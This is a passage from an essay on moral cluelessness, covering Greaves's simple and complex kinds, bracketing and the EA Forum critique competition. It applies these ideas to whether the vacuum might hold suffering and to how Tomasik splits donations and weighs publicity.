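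If a new argument breaks the tie, a later one may favor the other direction. *Unawareness as a computational constraint* discusses this problem for someone who hears a new argument about animals that reverses her conclusion. Since her reasoning had left something out, she should suspect that it still leaves out things that would reverse the conclusion again. The essay argues that she already had the relevant facts but hadn't finished combining them, so her estimate is like the running output of a long calculation. This seems reasonable when people have the facts, but we don't know whether anything feels good or bad to electrons.

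### Two kinds of cluelessness

Cluelessness means being unable to tell whether an act's total consequences are better or worse than the alternative's. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) distinguishes a harmless kind from a troubling one.

Her example of the harmless kind is helping an old lady across the road. This delays both people by a few seconds, which slightly delays others and eventually changes when somebody conceives a child. A different child is born, who does different things and has different descendants. These effects will almost certainly matter more than the help did, and they won't neatly cancel out. Similarly, someone who takes 10,000 steps, each randomly forwards or backwards, will typically end up about 100 steps from where she started.

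But the effects do cancel in expectation, because for every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks we can ignore it.

Greaves's answer relies on a principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when the evidence favours none of them. The principle can give different results depending on how we divide up the possibilities. If all we know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, we might give "red" a probability of ½, because the cover is either red or not, or we might list ten colours and give it 1/10. Greaves accepts that nobody has worked out exactly when the principle holds, but thinks it clearly holds when two stories mirror each other as closely as those about the old lady.

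In complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to expect one act to have better distant effects, other reasons to expect the alternative to, and no clear way to weigh them. Because the reasons differ in kind, they aren't symmetrical, and we have no grounds for calling the probabilities equal.

Physics involves both kinds. If all we know is that two electrons move apart, we have no more reason to think they are escaping pain than seeking pleasure. The choice between a quiet vacuum and a lively one is harder. If all striving is suffering, as Schopenhauer thought, a quiet vacuum is better. But quieting the vacuum would also end any happiness in it, and a particle at rest might be frustrated rather than content. These considerations come from different theories of welfare, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other.

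Greaves suggests that a person in this position should perhaps have a set of probabilities rather than a single precise one. Suppose the probability that a quiet vacuum is better could reasonably be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The expected value of making the vacuum quiet then ranges from −0.4V to +0.4V. A larger stake V widens this range in both directions, which increases the uncertainty without helping anyone decide what to do.

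Exact ties are also much easier to break. If two options have equal expected value and one of them also saves a child, that option is better. But if one option could be worth anything from −0.4V to +0.4V, adding a child's 60 years of life barely moves the range, which still includes both gains and losses.

### Malaria nets have distant effects too

Complex cluelessness also applies to ordinary projects. Greaves uses the example of malaria nets, where the usual estimate counts the benefit to children who would otherwise die. Saving a child also adds a person to the population for perhaps 60 years, and that person may have children. Lower child mortality may also change how many children other parents choose to have. There are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Greaves also mentions the worry that when foreign donors pay for clinics, citizens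 may put less pressure on their own governments to provide them.

The long-run effects of giving a child a bed net may be larger than the benefit to the child, and we don't know whether they are good or bad overall. If the child's distant descendants could influence the vacuum, our uncertainty about physics adds to our uncertainty about whether giving nets does good overall. Greaves thinks uncertainty about long-run effects helps explain why some people give less to charity than they otherwise would, or nothing.

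One rule she considers permits any act unless some other act has a higher expected value under every probability assignment in the set. Under this rule a donor may buy nets, support physics research or perhaps do neither. None of these choices counts as a mistake, but only because the rule forbids so little.

*A case for ignoring unawareness* considers the blunter response that we may as well assume the argument for cluelessness is wrong, because if it were right, we would have no good reason to choose one act over another. The essay acknowledges a good reply to this. We also have reasons that don't depend on adding up all consequences, such as compassion and honesty, and we can act on those when we can't compare total consequences. They favour helping a suffering hen over changing a patch of vacuum, because most people can feel compassion for a hen.

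### Setting aside what we can't assess

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, offer a way to keep judging acts by their consequences without letting the unknown ones paralyse us. They compare giving to a charity that provides malaria nets with giving to one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. In their example, the outcomes are worth:

| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future if resources run out | Future if they don't |
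|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

If the donor pays for a wish, resources have a 0.3 probability of running out. If she buys nets, the population may grow, and the probability could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. The expected values are:

- Wish: 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6
- Nets, at a probability of 0.3: 10 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 15
- Nets, at a probability of 0.8: 10 + 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 50 = −60

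So nets could be better or worse than the wish. Bracketing sets aside the future, about which the donor is clueless, and compares the two children, which favors nets by 10 to 1.

The proposal has two versions, which can lead to different choices. In one example, a coin may be biased in any way, and we have two options. Option A gives 1 unit of welfare to Ann however the coin lands, and 10 units to Bea if it lands heads or to Cal if it lands tails. Option B gives Ann nothing, but gives 20 units to Cal for heads or to Bea for tails. In bottom-up bracketing, we compare the options for one person at a time. We can't say which is better for Bea or for Cal, so we set them both aside and choose A for Ann's sake. But B produces 20 units in total however the coin lands, and A produces 11. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing, in which we look for the largest groups whose total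 welfare we can compare. Here that is all three people, so we choose B.

For physics, top-down bracketing seems to favour concrete work. A donor who can't tell whether a quiet vacuum is better than a lively one would set aside the distant regions of empty space and help the hens or children whose welfare she can compare. Kollin and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the far future in general. Some longtermists reply that certain events, such as human extinction, would fix the course of the future so firmly that we can predict what follows. Kollin and colleagues answer that we may still not know whether our efforts make such an event more or less likely. Reducing nuclear arsenals, for example, might weaken deterrence. A permanent change to the vacuum is harder still, because we also don't know which change would be better.

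But bracketing favors concrete work only if the donor accepts that she doesn't know which way to push. Someone who is confident that all physical activity is suffering isn't clueless about the vacuum, so bracketing gives her no reason to set physics aside.

### What critics answer

The philosopher Brian Hedden objects to a principle closely related to bracketing. He argues that if we can't compare two options for one person, a small benefit to somebody else needn't decide between them, because "there was no tie to be broken." Kollin and colleagues think he assumes what he is trying to prove, since on their view a person for whom we can't compare the options gives us no reason either way. Both sides seem to be restating their starting points.

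Bracketing can also rank three options in a circle, because it may set aside different people in each comparison. Someone who follows such a ranking might pay for a series of trades and end up with something worse than she started with. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by first ruling out plans that conflict with ordinary comparisons of total value. But they admit that their method may fail to recommend gathering information even when that seems clearly required. This is a serious weakness for decisions about changing physics, because the best argument for doing anything now is an argument for research.

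In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for essays criticising the argument that we are clueless about our acts' overall effects. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) lists the winners from 76 entries. Two of the three judges, Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni, co-wrote the bracketing paper, and DiGiovanni wrote the argument the essays criticised. The judges said the essays hadn't significantly changed their minds.

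Elliott Thornley won first prize for an essay proposing a rule that narrows the options a clueless person may choose. Roughly, she should avoid acts that aren't best on any probability in her set, and choose one that is uniquely best on at least one. The rule doesn't help much with the vacuum, because all three options pass. Making it quiet is best at a probability of 0.7, making it lively is best at 0.3, and saving a child is best at exactly 0.5, where the other two tie at zero. One judge objected that being best on a single probability is weak support, since the same act may look terrible on the others.

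Magnus Vinding, who also wrote about suffering in simple physical systems, shared second place. He argues that preferences should come in degrees. According to *Results*, one formula he gives takes the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges and divides it by the sum of their half-widths. Making the vacuum quiet has a midpoint of zero and a half-width of 0.4V, while saving a child is worth 60. If V is 10^720, the child comes out ahead by

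60 ÷ (0.4 × 10^720) ≈ 10^-718

which is hardly a preference at all. If we raise the top of the probability range from 0.7 to 0.71, the quiet vacuum comes out ahead by about 0.02 instead. Nobody can say whether 0.7 or 0.71 is the right limit, and one judge objected that the edges of such ranges are hopelessly fuzzy.

The other second-place essay, by Impartial Partially, defends bottom-up bracketing by arguing that moral reasons come from individuals, not totals. In the coin example, only Ann has a clear complaint. One judge found this partly persuasive but doubted that the best-motivated kinds of bracketing would guide action. Nets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others. If those people form separate groups that favour different choices, bracketing gives no answer.

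Bracketing gives concrete work some support, but only if we group those affected in a way that separates near effects from distant ones. This is easier if we treat regions of space and time as the recipients of welfare. Regions also fit the case of the vacuum better than persons do, though it seems odd to owe anything to a region of space.

### Should people promote concern for physics?

A person who cares about physics might try to persuade others to care too. This is risky for Tomasik, because he gives suffering more weight than most people do. If he convinces people that electrons matter, they may conclude that electrons are happy and that there should be more of them.

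He gives several reasons to speak up:

- If even an average person would judge that physics contains more suffering than happiness, wider concern should lead people to make it smaller or less active, if they can.
- A superintelligence might discover the issue anyway. Discussing it now would then do little to change the distant future but could make today's altruists wiser.
- Some changes might reduce suffering without reducing the amount of physics, which people with different values could all support. (He expects changes in the amount of physics to matter far more, so this doesn't reassure him much.)
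- Open discussion of moral questions tends to benefit many value systems.
- If people who focus on suffering raise the subject first, they can influence how others think about it.

On the other hand, hearing that physics might have welfare could give people who already want more physics another reason to expand it, and Tomasik thinks expanding it is probably easier than reducing it. If he stays silent, fewer people may think of doing either.

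Suppose that publicity is equally likely to lead to a reduction or an expansion, but that an expansion would add three times as much suffering as a reduction could remove. The expected change in suffering is

½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = +1

so someone who wants less suffering should keep quiet. If the two changes were the same size, publicity would make no difference in expectation. The factor of three is invented, and Tomasik says that the overall balance is unclear to him.

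Arvan's April Fools' Day post shows how easily people could come to accept enormous suffering in physics for the sake of even more happiness. Arvan jokes that a new big bang might be an instant of infinite happiness that outweighs all the misery of the dying universe. Tomasik sees no reason to think a big bang would be happy, but he takes seriously the possibility that people would make such a trade.

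Silence also has drawbacks. A group that hid its reasons for wanting a smaller universe would deserve little trust, and outsiders couldn't help it find its mistakes. Tomasik published his essay, so he hasn't been completely silent, although explaining an idea to interested readers is quite different from campaigning for it.

### Dividing the effort

Tomasik doesn't put all his effort into whichever cause has the highest expected value. The table shows his suggested split for $1,000, alongside what someone who maximised expected value would do:

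| Focus | Tomasik's split | If physics has the highest expected value | If digital minds do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear suffering, such as that of higher animals, especially in nature | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Insects and other creatures whose sentience is less certain | $250 | $0 | $0 |
| Digital minds in the far future | $400 | $0 | $1,000 |
| The most speculative questions, including physics | $250 | $1,000 | $0 |

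Tomasik bases the split on his moral parliament, an idea from Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Delegates for each moral view bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Dividing money is the simplest bargain. When one party's policy would harm another's cause, Tomasik imagines a compromise in which each gives way on what matters least to it.

If money keeps doing the same amount of good per dollar, giving the physics party $250 of the $1,000 still achieves a quarter of what it could have achieved with everything. If electrons turn out to have no welfare, the split wastes at most $250, whereas a maximiser would have wasted $1,000. A maximiser will object that if physics is 10^720 times as important as everything else, spending the other $750 elsewhere is a terrible waste. But maximising requires a common scale for comparing moral views, and Tomasik thinks the two-envelopes problem shows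 that there isn't one.

The parliament method doesn't determine how many seats each party should get, so the numbers can just reflect what a person already wanted to do. Someone with more ordinary values than Tomasik could use the same method and give physics one seat in a thousand. Tomasik's split is also much less cautious than it looks, because only 10 per cent goes to suffering that he considers clearly important, while 65 per cent goes to digital minds that mostly don't exist yet and to the most speculative questions.

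Dividing effort has a psychological advantage. Tomasik says he can now think about suffering in physics without fearing that it will take over his life and pull him away from helping animals. This removes much of the motive to stop thinking about it early.

Bargaining could also improve on a fixed split. The physics party doesn't yet know what to ask for, so it has little use for a large budget today. It could give most of its $250 to the other parties in return for their promise not to make permanent changes to physics before anyone understands them.

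### What several sides could accept

Tomasik advises against policies that are good only if particular assumptions about sentience and physics are true. He prefers to improve cooperation, wisdom and altruism, which should help no matter what people later discover. Four policies fit this advice, though each has drawbacks.

**Research** could cover what makes experiences good or bad, whether empty space stays active, and which changes to it are possible. Vinding's essay also recommends research, along with building up resources that can later be used for many purposes. At about $5,000 per life, a million dollars spent on research could instead save roughly 200 lives, and the research may find nothing. Knowledge about how to start vacuum decay could also help someone use it as a threat.

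Cooperation between people who want a quiet vacuum and people who want a lively one would reduce the danger that whoever gains power first imposes a choice on everyone. But each side would have to give up some of what it wants. Someone who thinks physics is full of suffering might have to accept a compromise that leaves most of that suffering in place, and she would need some assurance that the other side would keep its promises after she had kept hers.

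**Keeping irreversible choices open** means not setting off vacuum decay or creating universes until people understand the consequences far better. Tomasik quotes the physicist Adrian Kent, who pointed out that scientists normally ignore a hypothesis with a 1 per cent chance of being right, but that a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarmingly high when judging whether an experiment could cause a global catastrophe. Waiting loses little at first, because even a million years of delay puts hardly any galaxies out of reach. Even for someone sure that the vacuum is suffering, that delay would take up only one part in 10^914 of a 10^920-year future. The larger drawback is enforcement, since one reckless group could make an irreversible choice for everybody, and preventing that might require close supervision of what scientists build.

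**Leaving the decision to better-informed successors** makes sense because present ideas about physics may be badly wrong. Tomasik cites the philosopher Mark Hogarth's example of Immanuel Kant, who believed that reasoning alone could show that space is Euclidean. General relativity later overturned that view. Our ideas about which processes suffer could change just as much. But successors will also have their own values, and Tomasik fears that they would choose a vacuum that allows more life.
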